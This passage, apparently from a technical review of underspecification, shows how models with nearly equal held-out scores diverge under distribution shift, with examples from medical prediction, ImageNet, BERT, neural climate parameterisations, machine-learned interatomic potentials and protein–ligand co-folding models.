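D'Amour and colleagues first shifted each patient's whole history in the test records by a fixed number of hours, which changed the time of day but left the test results and their order intact. They then made the same shift and also removed every blood test outside the basic panel of seven, which includes creatinine. If a model relied only on the patient's physiology, its predictions should hardly change.

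All the models' scores fell and spread further apart, most of all when the researchers made both changes. To isolate the effect of the seed, D'Amour and colleagues compared two models with the same type of recurrent unit. Both models' risk estimates changed substantially, but one model was far more sensitive than the other. Many estimates crossed the threshold for raising an alarm, which reversed the decision. Most of these reversals concerned different patients or different times in the two models, a difference the average scores could not have shown.

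The alterations are an imperfect test of the requirement because even an ideal model might respond to them a little. Kidney function varies somewhat over the day, and the removed blood tests carry some real information about the patient. But this doesn't explain why two models that differed only in their seeds responded so differently. D'Amour and colleagues also trained a model without the time of day, and it matched the original held-out performance. The pipeline could therefore reach its score without the time of day, which would not have been possible in a structural failure.

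### A comparison from image recognition

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, from the ImageNet-C benchmark, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's held-out accuracy did not detectably predict its accuracy on the pixelated versions. A larger model, trained beforehand on 300 million images, was much more accurate on the corrupted photographs, but its copies still differed in accuracy on them.

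### What the copies can miss

Copies may agree only because too few were trained. If one training run in ten produces a model with a particular fault, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of ten copies will have it. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes 29 copies. Training with more seeds will not produce models that the pipeline's fixed choices exclude, as with the valve runs that all started near zero. D'Amour and colleagues list the optimisation method, batch size, learning rate and data representation among the choices that could each favour different models.

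The retinal and skin experiments probably understate the variation for another reason. All ten copies of each model began from a network pretrained on the same photographs, and only the later stage of training varied. D'Amour and colleagues varied both stages for BERT, a language model released by Google. They pretrained it five times from scratch, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on the main held-out test. On many of the stress tests, models from the same pretraining run had more similar results than models from different runs. A developer who starts from a single published network and changes only the fine-tuning seed would miss the differences between pretraining runs.

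The same experiment shows that one stress test cannot replace all the others. Held-out accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.40 with accuracy on sentences containing spelling mistakes, but only 0.07 with accuracy on HANS, a test in which shared words give a misleading clue. Correlations between scores on different stress tests were also mostly weak. When models differ more in overall quality, such correlations can be misleadingly high, because better models tend to do better on everything. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes this effect by measuring how well scores on one shifted test set predict scores on another after accounting for held-out performance.

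### Does better held-out accuracy carry over to shifted data?

In many cases it does, and this is the best argument for continuing to choose models by their held-out scores. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They scored each one on held-out data and on shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. On many datasets the points lay close to a straight line after a standard transformation of both axes:

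Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ m·Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + c,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the matching point on a normal curve, and m and c are constants for that particular shift. With m = 1 and c = −0.5, for example, a model with 90 per cent held-out accuracy would score 78 per cent on the shifted data, and one with 95 per cent would score 87. Both lose accuracy, but the better model stays ahead.

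The fit was often close. For 219 ImageNet models scored on a newly collected version of the test set, the line explained 99.6 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.996). For 162 satellite-image classifiers, R² was 0.984, even though the shifted images were several years newer and the score was for the worst-performing region of the world. Changing the model's design, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not away from it.

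Miller and colleagues prove that such lines arise in a simple setting with two classes of points in d dimensions. The shift changes the scale of the data and moves the centre of each class in a random direction. For linear classifiers trained without knowledge of that direction, departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d. As with the two random networks, this is because a shift chosen without reference to a model usually doesn't line up with that model's particular errors when there are many dimensions.

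These lines are compatible with the divergence that D'Amour and colleagues found, because Miller and colleagues compared models of widely differing quality, whereas the retraining protocol compares models of nearly equal quality. Suppose the transformed accuracies on shifted data have a standard deviation of 0.5 and R² is 0.984. The scatter around the line is then 0.5 × √0.016, or about 0.06, which is 2.4 percentage points for a model with 60 per cent accuracy. Two models with the same held-out score could easily differ by that much on shifted data, and the score would not help predict which one does better.

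Under some shifts, accuracy on the shifted data had no linear relationship with held-out accuracy. The most striking case was Camelyon17, a set of breast tissue images in which models look for tumour cells. Among models with 95 per cent held-out accuracy, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so random seeds alone did not cause it.

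Another exception came from adding random noise to small photographs. Miller and colleagues found an R² of only 0.44 when the noise was independent in each pixel, but 0.93 when it had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs themselves. The valve formulas illustrate a possible reason. Suppose the sensors misreport the two valve positions by random amounts n1 and n2, each with variance 1. The prediction is then off by a·n1 + b·n2. If both sensors always err by the same amount, just as the valves always moved together, the error variance is 1 for every formula because a + b = 1. If they err independently, the error variance is a² + b², which differs between formulas that fit the training data equally well. It is ½ for (½, ½) and 13 for (3, −2).

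Miller and colleagues say that if models' accuracy on shifted data is known to rise linearly with their accuracy on the held-out test, the best model for the shifted data is the one that does best on the held-out test. They state explicitly that not all shifts produce this linear relationship.

### When higher accuracy makes things worse

Models with higher held-out accuracy can even do worse under a stress test. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) re-examined Camelyon17. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, those with higher held-out accuracy usually did worse at the new hospital. The differences in held-out accuracy were small, so they also trained sets of classifiers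 with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. These covered a wider range of accuracies and made the downward trend obvious, although some plots also showed an upward trend.

A simple case shows how a structural failure can happen. Suppose a model estimates a quantity from two instruments, each with an error variance of 1. Averaging the readings halves the error variance to 0.5, so a model that uses both does better on the held-out test. At a new site, the second instrument has an error variance of 9. The average then has an error variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, while a model that ignores the second instrument still has an error variance of 1.

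Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of how they chose their models. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends disappeared. The plot instead showed a vertical band of models with similar held-out accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital, which is the usual sign of underspecification. Researchers who keep only the models with top held-out scores likewise cannot find out whether a discarded model would have transferred better.

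Teney and colleagues found inverse trends, to varying extents, in four of five further datasets. They acknowledge that nobody knows how common the problem is. Their results show that a developer can't assume a rising line for a new application, but they don't show that rising lines are rare.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

More recently, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks with rising lines do not include the kind of shift that would make misleading features harmful. If they are right, a line on such a benchmark would be weak evidence about whether models rely on those features. It would still be useful to someone whose application involves the same mild kind of shift.

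An overall trend can also hide opposite trends in parts of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a different source. Across all the new X-rays, the correlation between the models' held-out accuracy and their accuracy on the new X-rays was 0.86. The researchers then searched for a large subset with the lowest possible correlation and found one of 55,000 images, 77 per cent of the total, where it was −0.60.

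The trend can reverse on three-quarters of the images and still be strongly positive overall. Suppose that a model with better held-out accuracy scores 20 points higher than another model on 23 per cent of the images and 2 points lower on the other 77 per cent. Its overall accuracy is then about 3 points higher.

Because the search was designed to find a negative correlation, it could have found one by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. The correlation stayed negative, but its strength changed, when the two sets came from different families of network. It stayed positive in random subsets and was close to zero in subsets of the hardest images, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The size of the subset with a negative correlation varied greatly between datasets; the smallest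 was 6 per cent of the images, in a collection of sketches.

The practical significance of the subset is less clear. The selected X-rays differed only modestly from the full set in their recorded features. For example, one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68 per cent of the subset and 61 per cent of the full set. A hospital could not easily tell in advance which of its patients belonged to the subset. If it cared only about average accuracy on the new source, the model with the best held-out score would still usually be the right choice.

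Other recent results also suggest that how well held-out accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift depends on the shift. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on ImageNet and on two close variants of its test set, but only about 0.6 for drawings, sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined shifts in which the link between a record's source and its label changes, as might happen when hospitals contribute different proportions of sick patients. Across five seeds, held-out accuracy on the worst-performing group did not strongly predict worst-group accuracy after the shift, though five runs are very few for estimating a correlation. The size of the shift predicted performance well.

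The evidence supports using held-out accuracy to discard poor models. It also supports using it to rank good models when earlier work has found a linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy under a similar shift. For other shifts, a developer needs labelled data from the new conditions to check whether the ranking holds.

### How seed variance affects claims that one model is better

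Differences between seeds also make it harder to show that one method beats another. D'Amour and colleagues scored their five pretrained BERT models on a benchmark that measures social stereotypes in language models. The scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training data. A ranking based on one training run per method could easily be due to chance.

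Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, worked out what this means for medical imaging. They extend an analysis by Christodoulou and colleagues, who estimated that 86 per cent of papers on classifying medical images and 53 per cent of those on outlining structures in them made claims of superiority with more than a 5 per cent chance of being false. That analysis considered only the limited number of test cases. The standard error of the difference between methods A and B was

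SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B) / n,

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores from case to case, r is the correlation between those scores, and n is the number of test cases. Sanchez and colleagues add the variance due to the seed in each method:

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B) / n + δ_A² + δ_B².

The added terms are not divided by n, so testing on more patients does not reduce them.

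For example, two methods for outlining tumours might be scored by the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the predicted outline matches the true one exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap. Sanchez and colleagues use s = 0.197 for both methods, r = 0.67 and δ = 0.01. If method A scores 0.01 higher than method B on 1,000 cases, the standard error without the seed terms is 0.0051 and the chance that B is really as good or better is about 2 per cent, so most journals would accept the claim that A is better. With the seed terms, the standard error is 0.0150 and the chance rises to about 25 per cent.

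The same formulas give the smallest difference that keeps the chance of a false claim below 5 per cent:

| Test cases | Difference needed, ignoring seeds | Difference needed, with δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.023 |

The last column never falls below about 0.023, however many cases the researchers collect. To get below that, they need more training runs. If they train each method ten times and compare the averages, the seed variance falls to a tenth of its value for a single run, and a difference of about 0.011 is enough on 1,000 cases.

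The calculation needs the seed terms to support the claim that method A generally produces better models than method B, which is the claim most research papers make. A hospital choosing between two finished models does not need them, because it will use the model it chooses without retraining it. For the hospital, the ordinary standard error describes how precisely the test measures the difference between the two models on patients like those in the test set.

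The value of δ is also uncertain. Sanchez and colleagues took it from studies that retrained medical models with different seeds, where the standard deviation ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. Those studies had only 16 to 188 test cases, so some of the apparent variation between seeds is sampling noise, which the first part of the formula already includes. Sanchez and colleagues expect the overall variation to be smaller on larger test sets, which would make their estimates of false claims too high there, but they expect the variation within particular groups of patients to remain substantial.

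## Climate components, interatomic potentials and protein–ligand models

The medical models in the previous section make a separate prediction for each patient. Many scientific models, such as neural networks in climate simulators and in simulations of moving atoms, instead work inside a larger calculation, where their outputs help determine their next inputs. Their average error on stored data does not measure how they behave in that loop. Models that predict how a drug molecule sits in a protein have no such loop, but chemists may want to use them on altered proteins that the usual benchmarks leave out.

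### A neural network inside a climate simulator

A climate simulator divides the atmosphere into columns of grid cells and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. The cells are usually more than 25 km wide, and most clouds and turbulence are much smaller. The simulator therefore needs a *parameterisation*, a rule that estimates the combined effect of these small processes from the average conditions in a cell. Conventional rules are rough and need tuning by hand. Running a small, detailed cloud simulation inside every column is more accurate, but it takes too much computation for long climate projections.

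A neural network can learn to imitate those cloud simulations. Researchers run the computationally intensive simulator and record each column's state at each time step, along with the heating and moistening that the cloud simulation produced. They train the network on these pairs and measure its *offline* error on held-out pairs. They then replace the cloud simulations with the network. At each step, the network supplies the heating and moistening, the simulator updates the atmosphere, and the updated state becomes the network's next input. The error of this coupled simulation is the *online* error.

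The stored states all come from a simulator with the original cloud physics, so they do not include states that a network's own mistakes would produce. Suppose that whenever a column in the stored data is warmer than usual by T, it is also moister than usual by q, with q = T in suitable units, and that the true heating in one step is −0.1·T, which brings the temperature back towards normal. One network learns this rule and another learns 0.1·T − 0.2·q. The two rules agree only when q = T, but this holds throughout the stored data, so the networks have the same offline error.

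Suppose a small error warms the column without changing its moisture, so that q = 0. The extra warmth shrinks by 10 per cent at each step with the first network and grows by 10 per cent with the second. If the moisture stays the same, the extra warmth with the second network is about 97 times as large after 48 steps, which is one day in a simulator with half-hour steps.

### What 2,970 coupled simulations showed

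In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 2,970 networks and coupled each to a simulator to measure how well offline error predicts online behaviour. The simulated ocean-covered planet had 8,192 columns, each with 30 levels. A simulated year took 17,520 steps, so each network had to make about 144 million predictions to complete one.

Lin and colleagues compared nine designs and trained 330 networks of each. The standard design received the heating and moistening from the previous step as inputs, a form of memory. The other designs removed or changed an input, or changed the training. Within each design, they chose the number and width of the layers, the learning rate and several other settings at random. They counted a run as stable if it completed a simulated year without crashing.

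| Design | Stable runs | Median online temperature error of stable runs | Mean offline heating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.7% | 3.48 K | 1.93 K/day |
| Absolute-error loss | 75.1% | 4.64 K | 1.91 K/day |
| No dropout | 28.5% | 2.51 K | 1.85 K/day |
| Data from three climates | 70.0% | 3.24 K | 1.93 K/day |
| No memory | 10.0% | 4.28 K | 2.50 K/day |

Lin and colleagues hypothesized that offline error, online error and stability would improve together. Removing the memory did make all three worse, but two other changes reduced the offline error while improving only one of the other two measures and worsening the other. Training on the absolute error instead of the squared error made far more runs stable, though those runs were less accurate online. Removing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made the stable runs more accurate but caused more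 crashes.

The online errors include only the runs that finished, so a design could look inaccurate merely because its bad runs did not crash. The researchers checked for this bias by comparing errors from earlier in the year, when many of the runs that later crashed were still going, and concluded that it had not affected their results.

Offline error was still informative in some designs. Among the stable runs of the standard design, its rank correlation with online temperature error was 0.855, compared with 0.353 without dropout. The standard networks had dropout rates from 0 to 25 per cent, and the rate strongly affected both errors, which probably explains much of the higher correlation. Large differences in quality among Miller and colleagues' image classifiers raised the correlation in the same way.

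The networks within a design differed in size and training settings as well as in their seeds, so these results are not a clean test for underspecification. Comparing the standard design with the one trained on three climates comes closer. The three were a normal climate and two others with sea surfaces 4 K colder and 4 K warmer. The average offline error of the three-climate networks was within 0.1 per cent of the standard design's, but their share of stable runs was 27 percentage points higher. A developer choosing by offline error would have no reason to prefer the more stable design. Still, the two designs used different training sets, so this does not compare models from a single pipeline.

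The variation between networks also makes small experiments unreliable. Lin and colleagues estimate that detecting how leaving out ozone affects the online temperature error would take 384 networks per design, although 29 would be enough to detect the larger effect of dropout. The network with the smallest temperature biases came from a design that was less stable than the standard one.

### Climate networks that differ only in their seeds

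*Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence of underspecification in climate models. About 700 teams had entered a public competition for the best offline score on stored climate data. The researchers built five architectures based on the winners' designs and added an earlier one, the U-Net. They trained each of the six architectures in five ways, with three seeds for each, and coupled the resulting 90 networks to a simulator with realistic continents.

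Offline scores hardly varied between seeds, and most coupled runs were stable for the four or five simulated years of the test. Earlier simulations with full cloud physics had often crashed, so this is a considerable advance. But with one loss function, one of the three copies of a network from the third-placed team crashed midway through the fourth year. With another loss function, one copy of a recurrent network crashed in the fifth. In each case, the copies differed only in their seeds and had nearly equal held-out scores, so this is underspecification in the strict sense, although three seeds are too few to show how common such failures are.

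Extra inputs, such as the recent history of each column, improved the offline score of every network but had mixed effects online. One network that drifted badly with the standard inputs had the lowest temperature errors with the larger set. The network based on the winning entry was stable with the standard inputs but crashed within ten days when given the extra ones.

Almost all the networks also produced coupled simulations that were too warm at high altitudes over the poles and had too little water vapour in the tropics. Choosing a different seed or network would not remove errors like these, so their cause is probably something the networks share, such as the inputs or the training objective. One shared offline error in the cloud predictions was absent from the top two competition teams' predictions. Lin and colleagues suggest that it came from a physical constraint, found in earlier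 work to improve coupled simulations, that they had imposed on all 90 networks.

### When offline scores do rank climate networks

Offline scores were a much better guide to how long coupled simulations would last in a study of cloud microphysics, the formation and growth of droplets, ice and rain. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of network size and amount of training data in the ICON climate model. The offline R² (the share of the variation that a network explains) ran from 0.67 to 0.75, and the coupled simulations lasted between five days and at least ten years. Networks with a higher R² generally lasted longer, and the only pair out of order was a network with an R² of 0.713 that lasted two years and one with 0.722 that lasted 1.3 years.

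In Sarauer and colleagues' results, the offline score ranked the networks well by online stability, but nobody could have known from the scores alone that 0.73 would be enough for six stable years and 0.74 for at least ten. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that offline skill alone is not a good measure of online stability. Since the better networks also had more data or more capacity, the results are mostly evidence that better networks stay stable longer. *climt-paraformer* (2026) likewise reports that the network with the longest memory did worst both offline and online.

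The ICON experiments also show that damaging errors can be too rare to have much effect on an average score. Without a rule that stopped the amounts of water from becoming negative, the simulations crashed within days. In the stable version, the physical limits typically changed the network's output at fewer than 0.1 per cent of grid points in a step.

Good offline performance may also carry over to only part of a forecast. *Batched NN 4D-Var* (2026) used a neural network to correct errors in the European weather centre's forecasting system. After offline training, the correction worked well at short range but was less suited to longer forecasts.

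Pooling different kinds of network can produce a misleading correlation in either direction. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) compares fourteen networks from two families in a coupled simulation outside climate science. One family had higher offline errors but lasted longer in the simulation, so across all fourteen networks higher error appeared to be an advantage. Within a family, offline error did not help rank the networks by how long they lasted. Two networks whose errors differed by only 0.85 per cent lasted 326 and 389 steps.

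### Forces between atoms

Chemists study materials by simulating how the atoms move, in steps of around a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). Each step requires the force on every atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations can provide these forces, but with the most common method the computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A *machine-learned interatomic potential* is trained on stored quantum calculations to predict the energy and forces much faster.

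The force on atom i is the downhill slope of the total energy E with respect to the atom's position r_i:

F_i = −∂E/∂r_i.

If we think of the energy as the height of a landscape, any path that ends where it started has no net climb. The forces therefore do no net work around a closed loop:

∮ F·dr = 0.

Forces are *conservative* if they are the negative gradient of a potential energy function, and such forces keep the total energy of an isolated system constant. A network that predicts the energy and differentiates it always gives conservative forces. Other networks predict the forces directly, which is faster, but those forces may not be the gradient of any energy function.

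### Low force errors and collapsing simulations

Researchers used to compare potentials mainly by their errors on stored structures. In *Forces are not Enough*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran simulations with nine models on small organic molecules, water, a short peptide and a lithium conductor. They treated a simulation as unstable once bond lengths or atomic spacing went far outside the realistic range. For water they also measured diffusivity (how quickly molecules spread), which has a reference value of 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s. The table shows results for five of the models trained on the medium-sized water dataset.

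| Model | Force error (meV/Å) | Average stable time, out of 500 picoseconds | Diffusivity error (10⁻⁹ m²/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | too unstable to measure |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | too unstable to measure |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.18 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.04 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 2.23 |

DimeNet and NequIP had almost the same force error, but only NequIP's simulations remained stable. Stable simulations can also be badly wrong. SphereNet's were as stable as NequIP's, but their error in diffusivity was nearly as large as the diffusivity itself.

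A potential can be accurate on almost every structure in a dataset and still predict an extreme force for a rare arrangement of atoms. That force pushes the atoms into arrangements even less like the training data, where the predictions get worse, and the simulation soon collapses. Neither shorter time steps nor a larger sample of ordinary water structures made GemNet-T stable on water. Fu and colleagues cite another study in which more data did make a GemNet model more stable, and that dataset included high-energy arrangements.

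In the lithium conductor, a solid whose atoms move more slowly, most models were stable, and those with lower force errors generally estimated diffusivity better. *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields* (2026) also found that potentials of differing accuracy mostly gave similar atomic spacings in two of three test systems, although some potentials of one type were unstable. How much the force error matters depends on the material and on the property the chemist wants to estimate.

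The water results compare models with different designs, so they don't show that one pipeline could produce both a stable and an unstable potential. A potential can also be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the quantum calculations exactly. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) warns that common methods can seriously underestimate the errors of such a potential.

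Xiang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *UniMatSim*, screened the same candidate materials for stability with four copies of one potential that differed only in their seed. The copies passed 438, 438, 428 and 449 candidates, and 393 passed with all four. Of the candidates that passed with any given copy, 8 to 12 per cent did not pass with at least one other. If the copies had nearly equal test errors, as retrained copies usually do, this is a mild case of underspecification. Xiang and colleagues ran quantum calculations only on the 393 shared candidates.

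### Forces that create energy

Some developers of direct-force models hoped that a network would learn energy conservation from the data. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, tested whether such models learn it well enough for simulations. They measure the violation with the Jacobian J, the table of how each force component changes with each atomic coordinate. For conservative forces, J is symmetric. Their measure is

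λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖,

where ‖·‖ is the overall size of a table of numbers. It is 0 for conservative forces and 1 for forces with no conservative part.

Even a very small λ can matter. Take an atom on a spring in two dimensions, with the true force −k(x, y), and suppose a model adds a small sideways force c(−y, x). Then λ is about c/k. If the atom circles at radius r in the direction of the sideways force, the extra work in one lap is

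c·r × 2πr = 2πc·r².

The atom's total energy is k·r², so each lap adds a fraction 2πc/k of that energy, or about 2πλ. For λ = 0.004, the gain is 2.5 per cent per lap, while the error in the force is 0.4 per cent at every point. An atom circling the other way loses energy, so finding the net effect in a real liquid requires a simulation.

Bigi and colleagues trained a conservative and a direct-force version of the same network on water. The direct-force version had a λ of 0.004. In a simulation of an isolated system, where the temperature should have stayed near 300 K, it heated the water by about 7 K per picosecond. ORB, a general-purpose direct-force model not trained on this dataset, heated it about ten times as fast.

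A thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' speeds during the simulation, can hide the problem without solving it. When the researchers applied a strong thermostat to each atom separately, the temperature was right but the molecules diffused about five times too slowly. A thermostat that controlled only the total kinetic energy kept the average temperature right, but with ORB the hydrogen atoms were 36 K too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 K too cold.

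The direct version of the network had about 30 per cent more force error than the conservative one, so some of its bad behaviour may be ordinary inaccuracy. Bigi and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models become more accurate. They also kept most of the speed by using a network that predicts both kinds of force, taking the direct forces for most steps and the conservative ones every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and the run took about 20 per cent longer than one with direct forces alone.

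### When test error predicts simulated properties

In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) came much closer to comparing models with equal scores. They changed one design choice at a time in a potential called eSEN, trained each version on the same data, and checked whether it conserved energy in 81 simulations of inorganic materials.

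| Version of eSEN | Energy error (meV/atom) | Force error (meV/Å) | Conserved energy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.02 | 43.96 | Yes |
| Different distance functions | 17.65 | 44.83 | Yes |
| No smoothing at the cutoff distance | 17.60 | 44.69 | No |
| Limited number of neighbours | 17.30 | 44.11 | No |
| Direct forces | 18.66 | 43.62 | No |

The version with direct forces had the lowest force error in the table and still failed. The versions with no smoothing and with a limited number of neighbours both calculated forces from an energy, so conservative forces in principle were not enough. A computer moves the atoms in finite steps of length Δt, and over a simulated time T the energy drift has the bound

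drift ≤ C·Δt² + C_N·Δt^N·T.

Only the second term grows with time. N is the highest order to which the energy function has continuous, bounded derivatives, and C and C_N are constants independent of Δt and T. A smooth energy function has a large N, which makes Δt^N tiny.

Limiting the model to each atom's nearest K neighbours destroys this smoothness, because a slight movement can replace one neighbour with another and make the predicted energy jump. Such jumps hardly change the average error on stored structures, so they do not show up in the test scores.

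The versions differ in deliberate design choices, not in their seeds. But developers often make such choices by comparing test errors, and here the test errors differed little and did not indicate problems with energy conservation. The pipeline is therefore underspecified if we count the choice of design as part of it.

Test error became much more useful after Fu and colleagues excluded models that failed to conserve energy. Among the remaining models, those with lower test errors on energy also tended to predict thermal conductivity and vibrational entropy better. Fu and colleagues suggest that developers first test for energy conservation, then use test error to compare the models that pass. Their evidence comes from plots of several architectures and of variants of eSEN, so the rule is promising for these properties but may not hold for every material.

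Test error was a good guide to how well models predicted which materials are stable, even for models that did not conserve energy. On this task, where 1 is a perfect score, the earlier model eqV2 scored 0.815 and eSEN scored 0.831. They differed much more on thermal conductivity, where eqV2 had a relative error of 1.676 and eSEN had 0.340. Predicting stability depends mainly on energies, whereas thermal conductivity depends on the second and third derivatives of the energy.

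Small errors in force can become large errors in the second derivatives of energy. To estimate one, a chemist displaces an atom by a distance h and divides the change in force by h. An error δ in that change becomes δ/h, which is 20 times as large for h = 0.01 Å as for h = 0.2 Å. For the direct-force model Orb, the error in vibrational entropy was 476 J/K/mol with the smaller displacement and 34 J/K/mol with the larger. The error for eSEN was 13 J/K/mol.

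### Drug molecules in altered binding sites

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. *Co-folding models* such as AlphaFold3 jointly predict the protein's shape and the position of a small molecule, the *ligand*. Benchmarks commonly count a prediction as correct if the root-mean-square distance between the predicted and true positions of the ligand's atoms is within 2 Å. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* gives AlphaFold3's success rate on one such benchmark as 80.5 per cent, or 93.2 per cent when the user specifies the pocket. It also raises the concern that the training data may overlap with the benchmark.

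In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) used contrastive tests to find out whether these predictions depend on the forces that hold a ligand in place. They changed the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ligand in CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP. In one version, they replaced all 11 with glycine, which has almost no side chain. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. In the third, they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

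AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all placed ATP roughly correctly in the natural protein. When the binding-site residues were replaced with glycine, all four left ATP in much the same position. With phenylalanine, two kept it entirely inside the pocket, and the other two moved it but were still biased towards the site. With dissimilar amino acids, all four kept it in the original site, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. The results were similar for MEK1, which was in none of the models' training sets, except that RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced the ligand even in the natural protein.

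Masters and colleagues then repeated the changes on 285 protein–ligand complexes with AlphaFold3. More than half of the ligands that it had placed correctly stayed in the same position. For the natural proteins, 78 per cent of predictions with a confidence score above 80 were correct. After the changes, between 42 and 52 per cent of predictions with scores above 80 still had the ligand in its original position. AlphaFold3 therefore responded to many of the changes, but it often gave a confident prediction for a pocket that no longer existed.

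A contrastive test is reliable only if its expected answer is correct, so the researchers also ran physics simulations to estimate how often the ligand would stay bound. For ATP in CDK2, the probability was 0.61 in the natural protein, 0.42 with glycine and 0.00 with either of the other changes. ATP can stay bound in the glycine version because it still touches the protein's backbone, so a model that leaves it there is not clearly wrong. Leaving ATP in the pocket of the phenylalanine or dissimilar version is much stronger evidence of a mistake.

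Masters and colleagues also added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which should gradually stop it from binding. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first methyl group. They describe this as the expected response, but it came too early, because in their simulations the probability of binding was still 0.81 after one methyl group and fell to 0.06 after two. Boltz-1 kept the sugar close to its original site even after every addition.

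None of this establishes underspecification, because the researchers did not retrain any of the models. The similar mistakes on CDK2 suggest a common cause, and Masters and colleagues propose that it lies in the database search that gives most co-folding models related protein sequences and known structures. Changing a few amino acids probably leaves the search results, and therefore much of the input, unchanged.

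Related natural proteins often bind similar molecules in the same place, so a model that relies on them does well on ordinary benchmarks. The failure is underspecification if a model that responded correctly to the changes could score as well, and structural if it could not. Retraining one co-folding model with several seeds and running the binding-site tests on each copy would help distinguish the two. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones need the same tests to show whether they share the fault.

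A model that fails these tests may still help find drugs. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* cites the experience with AlphaFold2, which predicts proteins without ligands. In tests on known complexes, ligand positions predicted using AlphaFold2 structures were less accurate than those predicted using experimental structures. Yet when researchers used both kinds of structure to search for new ligands, they found similar numbers of similar quality with each. Such searches are the more relevant evidence for a team looking for new molecules that bind to a natural protein, but a team studying how mutations in the pocket make a drug stop working needs a model that passes the binding-site tests.

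## Why accurate prediction does not show what a model has learned

AlphaFold3 places ATP roughly correctly in the natural CDK2 protein, but the altered binding sites gave a reason to doubt that it has learned what holds ATP there. A chemist who saw only the natural protein could easily conclude that it has. The conclusion rests on a common and reasonable-sounding inference that if a model predicts a system well, something inside the model must correspond to how the system works. Scientists who accept this inference can train a network on their data, use an explanation method to find out what the network relies on, and publish the answer as a discovery about nature. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that the inference fails however accurate the model and the explanation are.

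### Two checks that leave out the system's structure

The argument involves a real system f that turns inputs into outcomes, a trained model h that predicts those outcomes, and an explanation g that describes h, such as a map of the pixels that most affected its output. *Reliability* is how well the model's predictions match the system's outcomes. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation describes what the model computes. The scientist, however, wants to know the causal or mechanistic structure of f, meaning which parts produce the outcome and what would happen if one of them changed.

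Neither check uses that structure. Measuring reliability takes only predictions and outcomes, and measuring faithfulness takes only the model and its explanation. Two models can therefore do equally well on both checks even if only one works the way the system does, and stricter versions would not distinguish them. Oh and Jin apply this argument to detailed accounts of a network's internal circuits as well as to simple maps of important pixels, because both describe the network rather than the system.

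They accept that a model's good record of prediction justifies believing its next prediction under similar conditions. They object to also inferring structure from that record, and they test this inference on three cases in which the model agrees with the system over increasingly wide ranges.

### Shortcuts that fail at a new hospital

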